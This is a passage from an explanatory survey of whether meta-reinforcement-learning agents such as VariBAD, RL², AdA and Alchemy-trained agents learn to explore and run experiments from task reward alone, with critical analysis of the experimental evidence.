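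A third network, the policy, chooses actions based on the agent's current state and beliefs. These beliefs are a probability distribution, so the policy receives the agent's uncertainty as well as its best guess.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested the VariBAD agent on a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. Each step on the goal gave a reward of 1, each step elsewhere gave -0.1, and the agent returned to its starting corner after every 15-step episode. A Bayes-optimal agent sweeps through the cells where the goal could be, then goes straight to the goal in later episodes. An agent using the equivalent of Thompson sampling picks one possible location, walks there, and then picks another, often crossing cells it has already checked. The VariBAD agent learned to sweep, and as it passed through empty cells, the decoder's predicted chance of reward there fell to zero.

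Zintgraf and colleagues compared these agents with one that knew where the goal was. On average, the Bayes-optimal agent matched the informed agent from the second episode onward, VariBAD from the third, and the Thompson-like method from the sixth.

VariBAD's exploration still counts as emergent. An extra training signal improves the agent's predictions, but in these experiments it trained only the encoder and decoder. The policy had to learn from task reward that visiting unchecked cells was worthwhile, because it received no bonus for reducing its uncertainty.

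Some related methods do not rely on task reward alone. Beck and colleagues describe DREAM, which trains a separate exploration policy and rewards it for information that helps identify the task. HyperX adds bonuses for novelty and prediction errors to VariBAD, then phases them out so that the agent is learning only from task reward by the end of training. Designers add this kind of help because, as Beck and colleagues explain, end-to-end methods such as RL² can need enormous amounts of data to learn complicated exploration.

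Without its decoder and prediction training, VariBAD would be essentially the same as RL², so comparing the two gives some idea of what explicit beliefs add. On simulated walking and running robots, only these two of the five methods tested adapted to a new task within the first episode. RL² scored lower than VariBAD when the robot had to discover whether to run forwards or backwards, and its training was slower and less stable. So explicit beliefs seem to make training easier, but an agent can learn to explore without them.

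### Larger memories and more tasks

RL² has performed less well in later comparisons. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, report that on several sets of simulated robot tasks it improves a little at first and then hardly at all. They suspect that one small recurrent network cannot cover the different strategies that varied tasks require. RL² does better with a newer training algorithm than with the original one, so part of the problem may lie in the outer loop, as Duan and colleagues found with the 50-armed bandit. VariBAD has had difficulties too, with a success rate that swung between 50% and 80% on a task in which a robot arm pushes objects.

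There is also some disagreement about how well these methods cope with tasks unlike those in training. Beck and colleagues expect memory-based agents to do badly because they have learned a procedure for one family of tasks, whereas MAML can keep training on new tasks. But Hoppmann and Scholz cite a comparison in which RL² scored about −150 on unfamiliar running tasks and MAML scored no better than −400. They could not determine why, and they warn that papers in this field use such different tests and measures that results are hard to compare.

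Since then, researchers have mostly replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer can access individual past steps directly, whereas a recurrent network has to compress them all into its running memory. TrMRL, a transformer agent, keeps RL²'s basic training scheme and outperforms it on simulated robots.

The largest system in Hoppmann and Scholz's history is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which they classify as a descendant of VariBAD. It has a transformer memory and trains on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. Each task block contains one to six episodes, and an automatic curriculum chooses tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at its current stage. Training on a larger pool of tasks consistently improved the agent's typical performance on new ones, and improved it more when the network or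 its memory was also larger. With a small pool, larger networks overfitted, becoming good at the training tasks in ways that did not carry over to new ones.

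## Do these agents run experiments, or only search?

An agent searches when it tries actions until one works, and experiments when it picks an action for what the result will reveal, even if the action achieves nothing by itself. In the eleven-armed bandit, guessing arm by arm is a search, while pulling the informative arm is an experiment, because that arm is never the target. The two are harder to tell apart in more complex tasks, because a search also produces information and an experiment may happen to succeed. It helps to check whether the agent's choice of action depends on what it does not yet know, and whether the result changes what it does next.

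### Poking blocks to find the heaviest

In *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Denil, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) built tasks around properties that an agent cannot see. In one task, four blocks of the same size stand in a row, and their masses change randomly between episodes. At each step, the agent can either push one block upwards with a fixed force or end the episode by guessing which block is heaviest. It gets a positive reward for a correct guess, a negative reward for a wrong guess or for not guessing within 100 steps, and no reward for pushing a block.

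The agent therefore has to decide when it knows enough to answer. Poking carries no penalty, but discounting reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and the agent is 80% sure. Answering now is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With γ = 0.95, one more poke is worthwhile only if it raises the agent's expected chance of being right above 81.6%. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 80.3%.

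Denil and colleagues also varied how much the blocks' masses tended to differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, the heavy block averaged 0.91 in the easiest version and the other three averaged 0.09. In the hardest version, the averages were 0.75 and 0.25. With γ = 0.95, agents trained on the easiest version answered as soon as they found a heavy block, which took about two pokes. Agents trained on the hardest version usually made at least four pokes, enough to test every block once.

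This is what we would expect if the agents poked according to the value of information, because a second heavy block is unlikely in the easy version and further pokes would rarely change the answer. But separate agents were trained on each version, so each could have learned a fixed habit that suited its own. A better test is whether a single agent adjusts from one episode to the next. Agents trained with γ = 0.99 tended to poke for longer when the two heaviest blocks were closer in mass. They could not see the difference in advance, so they must have been responding to what their pokes revealed. The relationship was noisy, however, and episodes with similar masses often differed greatly in length.

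The other task uses a tower of five blocks. Invisible bonds join some of them, and the agent must say how many separate pieces there are, which it can find out only by knocking the tower over. An agent could do fairly well by hitting the tower and then waiting a fixed number of steps. To test for this, Denil and colleagues took an agent trained with 0.1 seconds between actions and shortened the interval. Over most of the range they tried, the agent took about as many seconds to answer as before, although at the shortest interval this meant about ten times as many steps. It had apparently learned to wait until it could see the pieces.

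Another test examined whether it mattered which pokes the agent made. A random poke replaced each poke the trained agent chose, but the agent still decided when to answer and what to say. Its answers became less accurate in every version of both tasks, and in the tower task they also came later. The agent's own pokes were therefore more useful to it than random ones. Part of the difference may be due to familiarity, though, since the network had learned to interpret only the results of its own pokes.

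### Setting variables to find causes

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by training a separate set of agents on random tests from the beginning. Their tasks involve causal graphs, which are sets of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. B tends to take the same value as A if the arrow from A to B has a weight of 1, and the opposite value if the weight is −1. When a variable has several causes, their effects add up, and every variable also has a little random noise.

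Each episode has a new graph with five variables, one of which the agent never sees, and lasts five steps:

1. In each of the first four steps, the agent sets one of the four visible variables to 5 and sees what happens to the others.
2. In the last step, which serves as a quiz, a visible variable chosen at random takes the value −5. The agent sees which one it is, then picks a variable and receives that variable's value as its reward.

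Suppose A raises B and lowers C, and there are no other arrows. An agent that sets A to 5 will see B rise to about 5 and C fall to about −5. If A is at −5 in the quiz, C will be near 5, so the agent should pick C. Picking B would lose about 5. An agent that has learned nothing about the graph can still earn 0 on average by avoiding the variable at −5, while picking completely at random loses 1.25 on average.

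Dasgupta and colleagues kept 408 of the 59,049 possible graphs of this kind for testing, and made sure that no training graph was a relabelled copy of a test graph. On these unseen graphs, the agents that chose their own interventions earned significantly more in the quiz than the agents with random interventions. The same was true in further experiments with six variables and with more complicated causal effects.

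The agents also seem to have learned to treat the results of their interventions as evidence about causes. The hidden variable can make two visible variables rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. For example, if older people exercise less and are also less healthy, exercise will go with good health even if it does nothing. If age is hidden, watching more closely does not solve this problem, but making people exercise would. Dasgupta and colleagues compared their agents with others that could ask to see cases in which a variable happened to equal 5, but could not set it to 5. Overall, the agents that could intervene did only marginally better (p = 0.06), but their advantage was clear (p = 0.00001) in quizzes where the hidden variable would have made correlations misleading.

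The comparison with random interventions is weaker evidence that the agents designed their experiments. Dasgupta and colleagues allowed four interventions, enough to set each visible variable once, because working out a graph generally takes one intervention on each. An agent that picks at random covers all four variables only 9% of the time and tests 2.7 different ones on average. A fixed routine that sets the four variables in the same order every time, regardless of what remains unknown, would therefore probably beat random choice too. Comparing the agents with this routine would be a stronger test, as would allowing them only two interventions and checking whether the second depends on the result of the first.

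The task also sets aside the first four steps for gathering information. The agent cannot earn reward during these steps, and it loses 10 if it tries to answer the quiz early. It therefore gives up nothing by running tests, whereas an agent in the eleven-armed bandit has to give up reward to gather information, and an agent poking blocks has to delay its answer. The experiment is good evidence that task reward can teach an agent to carry out tests and interpret them, but not that the agent would choose to do so when it could be earning reward instead.

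### A world with hidden rules

Agents that poke blocks or set variables have only a few possible tests. Open-ended training gives an agent far more freedom, and so many tasks that it cannot learn a separate routine for each. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the landscape, the objects and the goals. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it does so. Hide-and-seek fits the same format, since the seeker's goal is to see the hider.

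Stooke and colleagues list trial-and-error experimentation among the behaviours that emerged. Their agent would try things until it recognised that it had reached its goal. It could not observe its reward, so it had to judge this from a description of the goal. But objects in XLand behave in much the same way in every task. An agent may need to find out where things are or what another player is doing, but it has few new rules to discover.

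In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added production rules in XLand 2.0. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of new objects. When the condition is met, the new objects replace the sphere and the cube. The designers can hide the whole rule from the agent, or only which objects it involves or how they must be placed. Even with modest limits on the number of objects and rules, there are at least 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

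In a typical training task, the agent's goal involves an object that doesn't exist yet, and it has to trigger a chain of one to four rules to produce it. The task also includes up to ten irrelevant objects, and some rules are dead ends that can use up something the agent needs. Bauer and colleagues included these so that the agent would not simply trigger every rule it could. Episodes last between 10 and 40 seconds, and one wrong combination can make the goal impossible for the rest of the episode. When the episode ends, the objects return to where they started, but the rules stay the same. An early mistake can therefore make the agent fail one episode but help it in all the later ones.

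### How AdA was trained

The Adaptive Agent, or AdA, trained on these tasks using the usual meta-RL procedure. The main single-player version had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of play at normal speed. At each step, it saw a small image of the world, its goal, any rules that were not hidden, its last action and reward, and how many episodes remained.

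AdA's training included no exploration bonus, but its curriculum used a measure of surprise, favouring tasks on which the agent predicted its own future reward poorly. Unlike a prediction-error bonus, this only affected which tasks AdA trained on, so its exploration can still count as emergent. Bauer and colleagues used only the error from the last episode of each block. They explain that errors are high in earlier episodes because the agent is exploring, which doesn't mean that it is playing badly. A smaller agent guided the first four billion steps of training, but this teacher had itself trained without any extra reward.

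Bauer and colleagues applied the same discount factor throughout a task block, even across episode boundaries, so early exploration could get credit for reward in later episodes, as in RL². Episodes last up to 300 steps, so the amount of credit depends heavily on the discount factor. For example, reward 300 steps ahead would count for 5% as much as immediate reward at γ = 0.99, and 74% as much at γ = 0.999.

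### What AdA learned to do

The hand-made test task *Wrong Pair Disappears* shows what AdA does with several attempts. The agent's goal is to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube when the right pair of objects comes together. Another destroys objects that the agent needs. The agent can see only part of the world at a time, and it can drop from some ledges but not climb back onto them.

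When AdA has only one or two episodes, it tries different combinations of objects and comes across either the solution or the dead end. With more episodes, it collects the right pair sooner and takes a more direct route. By the last of eight episodes, it does nearly as well as a version of AdA that had extra training on the test tasks. Bauer and colleagues saw the same progression in many other tasks.

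On over 80% of 1,000 generated tasks that it had not seen in training, AdA scored higher in the last episode of a block when the block had more episodes. In a two-player version, pairs of agents improved on almost 90% of tasks. The largest gain usually came from adding a second episode. Scores kept rising up to 13 episodes, even though AdA had never trained on blocks of more than six.

To compare AdA with people, Bauer and colleagues recruited 100 players, who practised on 23 tasks and then attempted the 30 hand-made ones. Each player saw a task with only one block length, because a person's memory can't be reset. On the median task, both AdA and the people scored higher with more episodes, and AdA improved at least as steeply. On a few tasks, one group did clearly better than the other. People could use one object as a tool to push two others together, which AdA could not do, probably because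 such tasks were very rare in its training. AdA could solve a fiddly task, with eight objects on a plateau, that the human players could not.

The comparison supports the claim that AdA adapts in about as many attempts as a person. It provides less evidence about whether AdA reaches its answers in the same way as a person. Some players experienced lag, which may have lowered their scores, and AdA already had a century of practice in similar worlds.

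### What AdA's adaptation depends on

Removing or changing parts of the system shows what AdA needed in order to improve from one episode to the next:

- **Memory.** A plain recurrent network of the same total size failed to adapt. Most of the transformer's advantage came back when Bauer and colleagues let the recurrent network look up 64 stored pieces of its past. A longer memory also helped the transformer, even in blocks that already fitted within a shorter one.
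- **Model size.** Larger networks scored higher, and their advantage grew with the number of episodes. However, they also need more computation per step. With the same total computation, performance peaked at a transformer of about 57 million parameters, well below the largest one tested, which had 265 million.
- **Tasks.** Variety mattered as well as the size of the training pool, which was either 200 million or 25 billion tasks. When every task took place in the same empty room, making the transformer larger than 42 million parameters lowered its scores, whereas with thousands of different landscapes larger networks kept improving. (The agents in these two conditions had different teachers, so the comparison isn't a clean one.)
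- **Curriculum.** Agents that trained on tasks picked uniformly at random did much worse, both in their first episode and after several. A simple filter that removed tasks that were too easy or too hard helped a lot. The curriculum based on prediction errors did better still, particularly in long blocks.
- **Block length.** Agents trained on blocks of up to six episodes stopped improving after about 13. Raising the limit to 24 in training let them go on improving in blocks that lasted over half an hour. More memory helped with this, but only if the training blocks were longer as well.

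The last result is the most relevant to exploration, since it suggests that agents learn to use long experience only if they have trained on tasks where it helps. Bauer and colleagues believe that the longer blocks taught agents to explore better and to refine their solutions better, but the scores don't distinguish these two effects. An agent could improve over many episodes by testing more useful combinations, or by getting quicker at carrying out the first solution it found.

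### Is AdA's exploration hypothesis-driven?

Bauer and colleagues describe AdA's behaviour as "hypothesis-driven exploration", which suggests that AdA guesses what the hidden rules might be and chooses combinations of objects to test its guesses. They base this description largely on watching what the agent did in particular tasks.

Much simpler strategies would produce similar recordings. An agent could try combinations at random, remember any that earned reward and repeat them in later episodes. It would come across solutions and dead ends, and improve with more attempts. If it also remembered its failures and avoided them, it would improve faster and look more methodical. Neither strategy would require the agent to consider which rules were still possible or pick the combination that would best tell them apart. Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with agents that had other memories and curricula,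 but not with agents that searched in these simpler ways.

One experiment changed what AdA knew by having an expert control its body for the first episode while AdA received the usual images. AdA then took over. In one task, a hidden rule requires the agent to bring together two objects of the same colour. Without help, AdA tries various objects until it finds the right rule. After the demonstration, it triggered the rule immediately and got a perfect score. When the solution needed three or more rules, AdA tended to remember only some of them and went on exploring. Its exploration therefore depends on what it has already seen, and largely stops once it has the answer. This distinguishes AdA from an agent that wanders at random, which would have kept exploring, but not from one that merely repeats whatever last earned reward.

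Another experiment changed how useful early information would be by varying the number of episodes. AdA can see how many episodes remain, and with seven still to come, it might be worth giving up some reward in the first to learn more about the rules. Bauer and colleagues compared AdA's first-episode scores in blocks of one episode and blocks of eight, and found them almost identical. AdA also did as well in its first episode as an agent trained only on single episodes, so learning to adapt had not led it to sacrifice more early reward.

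Bauer and colleagues offer two explanations. The best policy in XLand 2.0 may be the same in both cases. This seems plausible for many tasks, since an agent that doesn't know how to reach its goal earns nothing, and trying combinations is the best way both to succeed now and to learn for later. Alternatively, training may have made AdA short-sighted, because it counted reward from every episode and discounted later reward. Scores are also an indirect measure of exploration, since AdA could have tried different things in the longer blocks without losing any reward. Still, this was the most direct test of whether AdA explores more when it has more time to use what it learns, and the results showed no sign that it does.

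### An agent that revealed the rules but did not use them

Wang, King and colleagues (2021), in *Alchemy*, show how much a controlled comparison can add. Alchemy is a smaller game that inspired the production rules of XLand 2.0. The player has a cauldron, three stones and twelve potions. Dipping a stone in a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's size, colour or shape, which determine whether the stone is worth −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The player collects the points by dropping the stone in the cauldron. Potion effects and stone values stay the same for a task block of ten one-minute episodes and then change.

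There are 167,424 possible sets of rules, or "chemistries", but some principles hold in all of them. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects, so a player who knows this can learn about both from a single test.

With so few possibilities, Wang, King and colleagues could program an ideal observer. It lists every chemistry that fits the results so far and uses the list to plan the best actions for the rest of the episode. They also wrote a random heuristic, which dips a stone in random potions until the stone is worth 15 points, puts it in the cauldron and moves on to the next one. The table compares both programs with agents trained by meta-RL. The "symbolic" version of the game replaces images and movement with a list of objects and a simple choice of which stone to put where.

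| Player | Average score per task block |
|---|---|
| Oracle, which knows the chemistry from the start | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Transformer agent, 3D version | 156.2 |
| Transformer agent, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| Recurrent agent, 3D version | 140.2 |

The ideal observer scored only about four points less than the oracle, so finding out the chemistry costs very little in this game if a player goes about it well. Yet after more than four million training blocks, the transformer agent had closed only about 8% of the gap between the random heuristic and the ideal observer. Difficulty with vision or movement cannot explain this, because the agent did no better on the symbolic version after a billion blocks. (In the 3D version, both agents first had to practise on a simpler game with extra reward for using potions. The symbolic agent had no such help.)

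After each episode, Wang, King and colleagues worked out how many chemistries were still possible given what the transformer agent's actions had revealed. The actions narrowed these down effectively, but the agent used more potions than the ideal observer in the first episode. It also used no fewer in the last episode than in the first, whereas the ideal observer needed fewer once it knew what the potions did. The agent's choices also fitted a model of a player who had never noticed that potions come in opposite pairs.

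The agent produced the information it needed but did not use it. Only the comparison between early and late episodes showed that it had gained very little from its tests. Someone watching a recording would have seen it try one potion after another and could reasonably have called this experimenting, and a measure of how much its actions revealed would have supported that description.

To find out what was missing, the researchers trained agents on a symbolic version in which the input included the ideal observer's list of remaining chemistries. These agents scored much higher, used fewer potions by the end of a block and took advantage of the opposite pairs. They could act well when given the right beliefs, so the original agent seems to have had trouble forming such beliefs from what it saw.

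A smaller change nearly solved the problem in the symbolic game. The network also had to learn to report how many stones and potions of each kind were on the table. Its scores then approached the ideal observer's, and its potion use fell during a block, even though it received no extra information during the test. As in VariBAD, the extra signal trained the network to represent its situation and did not reward it for exploring. Task reward had already given the network an incentive to learn about the chemistry, but had not by itself taught it to interpret the evidence.

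### A fairer test for open-ended agents

Some newer systems do better on Alchemy, but it is not clear that they learn much during a block. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on a text version of the game, with no special training on it, and Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini beat the random heuristic. But no model improved significantly over the block unless the researchers explained the general principles or prompted it to summarise what it had learned. Gemini seems to have worked out enough in its first episode to do well immediately, which would leave less room for improvement.

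Open-ended agents such as AdA raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Hoppmann and Scholz warn that without precise definitions and measures, it remains hard to tell whether the abilities that emerge in large models are genuine meta-learning. Alchemy's measures could help. Researchers could compute an ideal observer for a handful of XLand 2.0 tasks with a limited set of possible rules, though not for all 10⁴⁰ tasks.

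Bauer and colleagues have already made tasks that could help test whether AdA runs experiments. Their "same signature" tasks all have the same landscape, goal and number of hidden rules, so an agent cannot tell at the start which task it is in. In one, it has to bring together two objects of the same colour. In another it has to trigger three rules, and in a third, two of the three rules are dead ends. Researchers could list the rules that were still possible after each of AdA's attempts, and check whether its next combination shortened that list faster than a random choice would, or a methodical search that never repeats a failure. They could also change the result of a single test and see whether AdA's next choice changed with it. An agent that was testing hypotheses should respond differently to different failures, because each would rule out different possibilities, whereas an agent working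 through a fixed list of combinations would try the next one regardless of the result.

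## Which conditions must hold, and what happens when one is removed?

One way to find out what emergent exploration depends on is to remove some feature of the training and see whether the exploration disappears. Bauer and colleagues did this with AdA's memory and its pool of tasks, but nobody can say what ideal exploration would look like in a world as complicated as AdA's. Rentschler and Roberts ran similar tests on slot machines and small mazes. They proposed that an agent trained only on task reward will learn to explore if three conditions hold:

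1. Tasks recur, so that early discoveries stay useful.
2. The agent has a memory that lasts from one episode to the next.
3. Training gives an action credit for reward that comes much later.

The value of information suggests why each condition might matter. If the task changes after every episode, or the agent forgets everything, information has no value because it cannot improve later choices. Without credit for later reward, information is still useful to the agent, but training does not credit the actions that produced it with the reward it later brings. Rentschler and Roberts therefore expected exploration to disappear whenever they removed one of the conditions. On slot machines, however, it seemed to persist without credit for later reward.

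### A language model that predicts reward

The agent is Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, retrained to predict rewards instead of writing text. It reads a record of recent actions, observations and rewards, and predicts how much reward will follow from each possible next action. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, so no undirected noise enters its choices during the test.

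In the bandit task, the agent chooses among three machines that each give a reward of 1 or 0, and each episode is a single pull. After every episode, new machines replace the old ones with probability 1/n, so a task block lasts n episodes on average. The maze task is a version of Frozen Lake, a grid with a start, a goal and several holes to avoid. Reaching the goal in t steps gives a reward of 1/t, so shorter routes earn more.

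In Rentschler and Roberts's main experiments, blocks averaged 30 episodes, the memory held 1,024 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads), and reward in the next episode counted 0.9 times as much as reward in the current one. They then varied these settings one at a time. On their scale, 0 is the average score of random play and 1 is the score of an oracle that knows the best choice.

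| Setting | Bandit score | Grid score |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Blocks of 10 episodes on average | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Blocks of 3 episodes on average | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Blocks of 1 episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |
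| No credit across episodes | no appreciable fall (no score given) | 0.408 |

The grid task needs a longer memory than the bandit task because each grid episode has more steps to record. The bandit agent did at least as well with 256 tokens of memory as with 1,024, so more memory isn't always better. On harder tasks with rare rewards, *METTA* (2026) reports that an agent with a long memory across episodes improved quickly, while agents with other kinds of memory stayed well behind. One of those agents tended to explore in similar ways from episode to episode.

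### Not exploring, or nothing to gain?

Rentschler and Roberts measured exploration mainly by the reward it brought in. This measure cannot support their conclusion that exploration collapses without recurrence or memory.

When a block lasts one episode, the agent pulls one unfamiliar machine and never sees it again, so no strategy can beat random play on average. Thompson sampling, which explores by design, scored −0.066 in this setting, and ε-greedy scored −0.083. Neither can be worse than random here, so their negative scores give an idea of the noise in the measurements. We therefore can't tell from the trained agent's score of 0.043 whether it had stopped exploring, because exploring would not have improved its average score.

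The memory result has the same weakness. An agent with 32 tokens of memory might still try different machines but forget what they paid. Its score shows that it can't benefit from exploring, but not whether it explores. Counting how often each agent picks a machine it has rarely tried would help distinguish these two failures, as would giving an agent trained on single-episode blocks the same machines for 30 pulls.

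Rentschler and Roberts recorded where their agents went in one of the grids over ten trials. The agents spent about 9% of their time in holes in the first three episodes and 0.2% from the eighth episode on, so they had evidently learned where the holes were. The record is weaker evidence of bold early exploration, because the agents spent 85% of their time in the first three episodes on the starting square and the one below it, and spread out more later. In some trials they never found the goal, and in the worst cases they kept walking into walls.

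Some of the exploration also came from random play in the training data and in the agent's memory, so the experiments don't test whether an agent could have gathered useful experience for itself. Rentschler and Roberts also don't say whether the play in memory came from the same machines or maze as the test. If it did, the agent began with information it had not chosen to collect.

### Exploration without credit for later reward

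Rentschler and Roberts removed credit across episodes by setting the discount factor between episodes to 0. In the bandit, this trained the agent to maximize only the reward from its next pull. The agent still did about as well as before.

In the grid, the same change lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408, each with a margin of error below 0.1. The paper also reports that the main agent closed 55.2% of the gap between random play and the oracle, which would make the drop smaller, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy. The agents without this credit could still do fairly well because training still credited each step for reward later in the same episode. An agent that must find the goal to earn any reward will search for it even if there is no next episode.

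Rentschler and Roberts explain the bandit result as "pseudo-Thompson sampling". Ordinary Thompson sampling tries unfamiliar machines because its random guesses about their payout rates vary widely and are sometimes the highest. A network trained to predict the next reward should learn each machine's average payout. But if its predictions varied like random draws from the plausible range, an agent that always chose the machine with the highest prediction would be doing Thompson sampling without any instruction to explore.

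They suggest that a transformer's predictions vary in roughly this way because they depend on the messy details of its context. As evidence, they ran an agent several times on identical slot machines, starting from different random histories. Its choices differed between runs at first, then became more consistent as it gained experience. They also cite *Transformers as Stochastic Optimizers*, a theoretical study which found that a transformer can generate random numbers, either from randomness in its data or by calculation. That study concerns what transformers can represent, in the context of network training methods such as stochastic gradient descent. It doesn't show that a transformer would learn to generate random numbers by learning to play slot machines.

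Pseudo-Thompson sampling is therefore a conjecture, which Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge they have not established theoretically. Training would normally work against it. Suppose an untried machine is equally likely to have any payout rate from 0 to 1. Always predicting 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25, while predicting a random draw from that range gives 0.33. A network trained to reduce squared error should learn to stop making random draws, unless it learns imperfectly.

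The differences between runs are weak evidence too. A player who always chose the machine with the best average so far, without any randomness, would also make different choices after different histories and then settle on one machine. A better test would hold the averages fixed and vary the number of pulls behind them. Under Thompson sampling, a machine with a slightly worse average should get plenty of tries if that average comes from two pulls, and almost none if it comes from two thousand.

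### Greedy play may be enough

There is a simpler explanation for the bandit result, which is that the task hardly requires deliberate exploration. Rentschler and Roberts compared their agent with Thompson sampling and ε-greedy but not with a purely greedy player, and we can work out roughly how such a player would do. Suppose again that every payout rate is equally likely, and that the player begins with no information but has correct beliefs. Its first pull pays 0.5 on average, the same as random play. It stays after a win, when the machine pays 2/3 on average, and switches after a loss to a machine that pays 1/2. The second pull therefore averages 0.583. An oracle averages 0.75, so on Rentschler and Roberts' scale the second pull scores

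(0.583 − 0.5) / (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.33

The third pull scores 0.5, and later ones score more. Over blocks that average three pulls, the greedy player's total is about 0.34. Rentschler and Roberts' agent scored 0.325 on such blocks, even with credit for later reward. I would not put much weight on how closely these scores match, since their paper doesn't give the distribution of payout rates, but the comparison shows that short blocks leave little room for anything beyond greedy play.

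Longer blocks leave only a little more room for exploration to help. In Duan and colleagues' tests with five machines, greedy play beat Thompson sampling over 10 pulls and matched it over 100. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) proved in general terms, in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, that a greedy player can get stuck on a worse machine for good. Greedy play is safe in the long run only if a player can tell that a machine is worse from its payout rate alone. This is true of two linked machines that pay with probabilities p and 1 − p, since a machine that pays 40% of the time must be the worse one, but it isn't true of unrelated machines. However, Slivkins and colleagues note that the chance of getting stuck can be very small. The losses also build up over an unlimited run, so a block of about 30 pulls may end before they amount to much.

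Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit would be a better test of whether training must credit later reward. Pulling its informative arm means giving up immediate reward, so an agent trained to value only the next pull has no reason to choose that arm, and Thompson sampling never does. If an agent trained without credit for later pulls still chose the informative arm first, neither greedy play nor pseudo-Thompson sampling could explain it. Until someone finds such an agent, it seems best to say that training needs to credit later reward when getting information means giving up immediate reward, but may not need to when the agent can learn enough by choosing the action that already looks best.

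Giving an agent more credit for reward in later episodes does not always improve results. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) got their best results in two tasks by counting the next episode's reward at 0.6 of its value, and in Minesweeper at 0.9. But *MAGE* (2026), which also trains language agents, reports lower final success when training gives no credit across episodes.

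### When it is better not to learn

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) worked out in advance when exploring should be worthwhile, then counted how often trained networks explored. This avoids the problem of measuring exploration by reward.

Their bandit has a safe machine that always pays 0 and an uncertain one. At the start of each block, the uncertain machine's average payment μ comes from a bell curve centred on −1 with standard deviation σ_p. Individual pulls then vary around μ with standard deviation σ_l. The uncertain machine is usually worse, but an agent that finds a good one can use it for the rest of the block. If the agent has T pulls and spends the first n of them on the uncertain machine, its expected total is

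−n + (T − n) × E[μ × P(μ̂ > 0)]

where μ̂ is its estimate of μ after the trial. The trial costs 1 per pull on average. Afterwards, the agent stays with the uncertain machine only if its estimate is above 0.

Suppose that σ_p is 1 and that pulls have no noise, so a single pull reveals μ. The agent can then expect to gain 0.083 on each remaining pull from being able to choose. Trying the machine loses the agent 1 on average, so it is worthwhile only if the block lasts at least 14 pulls. If σ_p is 0.5, good machines are rarer, and the block must last at least 237 pulls.

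Noise makes information more expensive, because the agent needs more pulls to get a reliable estimate. With σ_p = 1 and 100 pulls, the formula gives the following results:

- With no noise, the agent should try the uncertain machine once, for an expected total of 7.2.
- With σ_l = 1, it should try it twice, for an expected total of 2.3.
- With σ_l = 2, it should never try it. It would need a longer block, and with 1,000 pulls the best trial lasts about 17.

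The formula slightly underestimates the value of exploring because it fixes the length of the trial in advance. In the example with σ_l = 2 and 100 pulls, an agent could do a little better than 0 by trying the machine once and continuing only if the result was encouraging. The boundary is therefore approximate, but the general pattern holds.

Lange and Sprekeler then used the RL² method to train recurrent networks on many combinations of spread, noise and block length. They tested the networks on machines for which μ was always −1, and counted pulls of the uncertain machine. These pulls lose reward on average, so a network that makes them is giving up reward to learn about the machine. The networks fell into two groups, much as the formula predicts. Some explored and then settled on whichever machine seemed better. Others took the safe machine every time, even in blocks where the uncertain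 one would have given more reward.

The networks in the second group had memory, recurring tasks and credit for later reward, but they learned a fixed habit because the time available was too short for the gains from adapting to make up for the reward lost in doing so. Near the boundary between the groups, training runs with the same settings could end in either behaviour, so averaging over many networks can make exploration look moderate when some networks explore and others don't.

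Lange and Sprekeler found a similar pattern in a six-by-six grid with three hidden rewards. The smallest is always in the same place, the medium one can be in any of 5 places, and the largest and most distant can be in any of 11. Each time the agent collects a reward, it returns to its starting corner. Agents trained with only 10 steps per block learned to walk back and forth to the small reward. With 20 steps, they learned to look for the medium one, and with 50, for the largest.

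All the agents had 100 steps in the test. Those trained on 10 steps kept returning to the small reward, although they now had plenty of time to look for a better one. Every agent had the same amount to gain from exploring during the test, so the difference in behaviour must have come from training. Rentschler and Roberts' experiments lack this comparison. The agents trained on longer blocks also took account of the time left within a block, and switched to the nearby small reward when they could no longer reach a better one.

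### Tasks that vary, and other qualifications

A task has to stay the same within a block, but Lange and Sprekeler's results show that it also has to differ between blocks in ways that affect what the agent should do. If the same answer is nearly always right, the outer loop can store it in the weights and the agent has nothing to find out.

AdA's results with different task pools suggest that the number of training tasks also matters. In *Context and Diversity Matter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the motion of a pole balanced on a cart, with gravity, masses and pole length varying between versions. A network trained on 4 versions predicted those well but new ones poorly. One trained on 8,000 widely varied versions predicted new ones much better, though it needed more than 10 steps of experience to overtake the first network. The experiment tested prediction,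 not exploration, but it suggests that an agent trained on only a few tasks may learn to recognise which one it is in without learning how to investigate a new one.

Training can fail even when all these conditions hold. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) describes agents that learn to avoid exploring because exploring lowers their reward before they have learned to use what they find.

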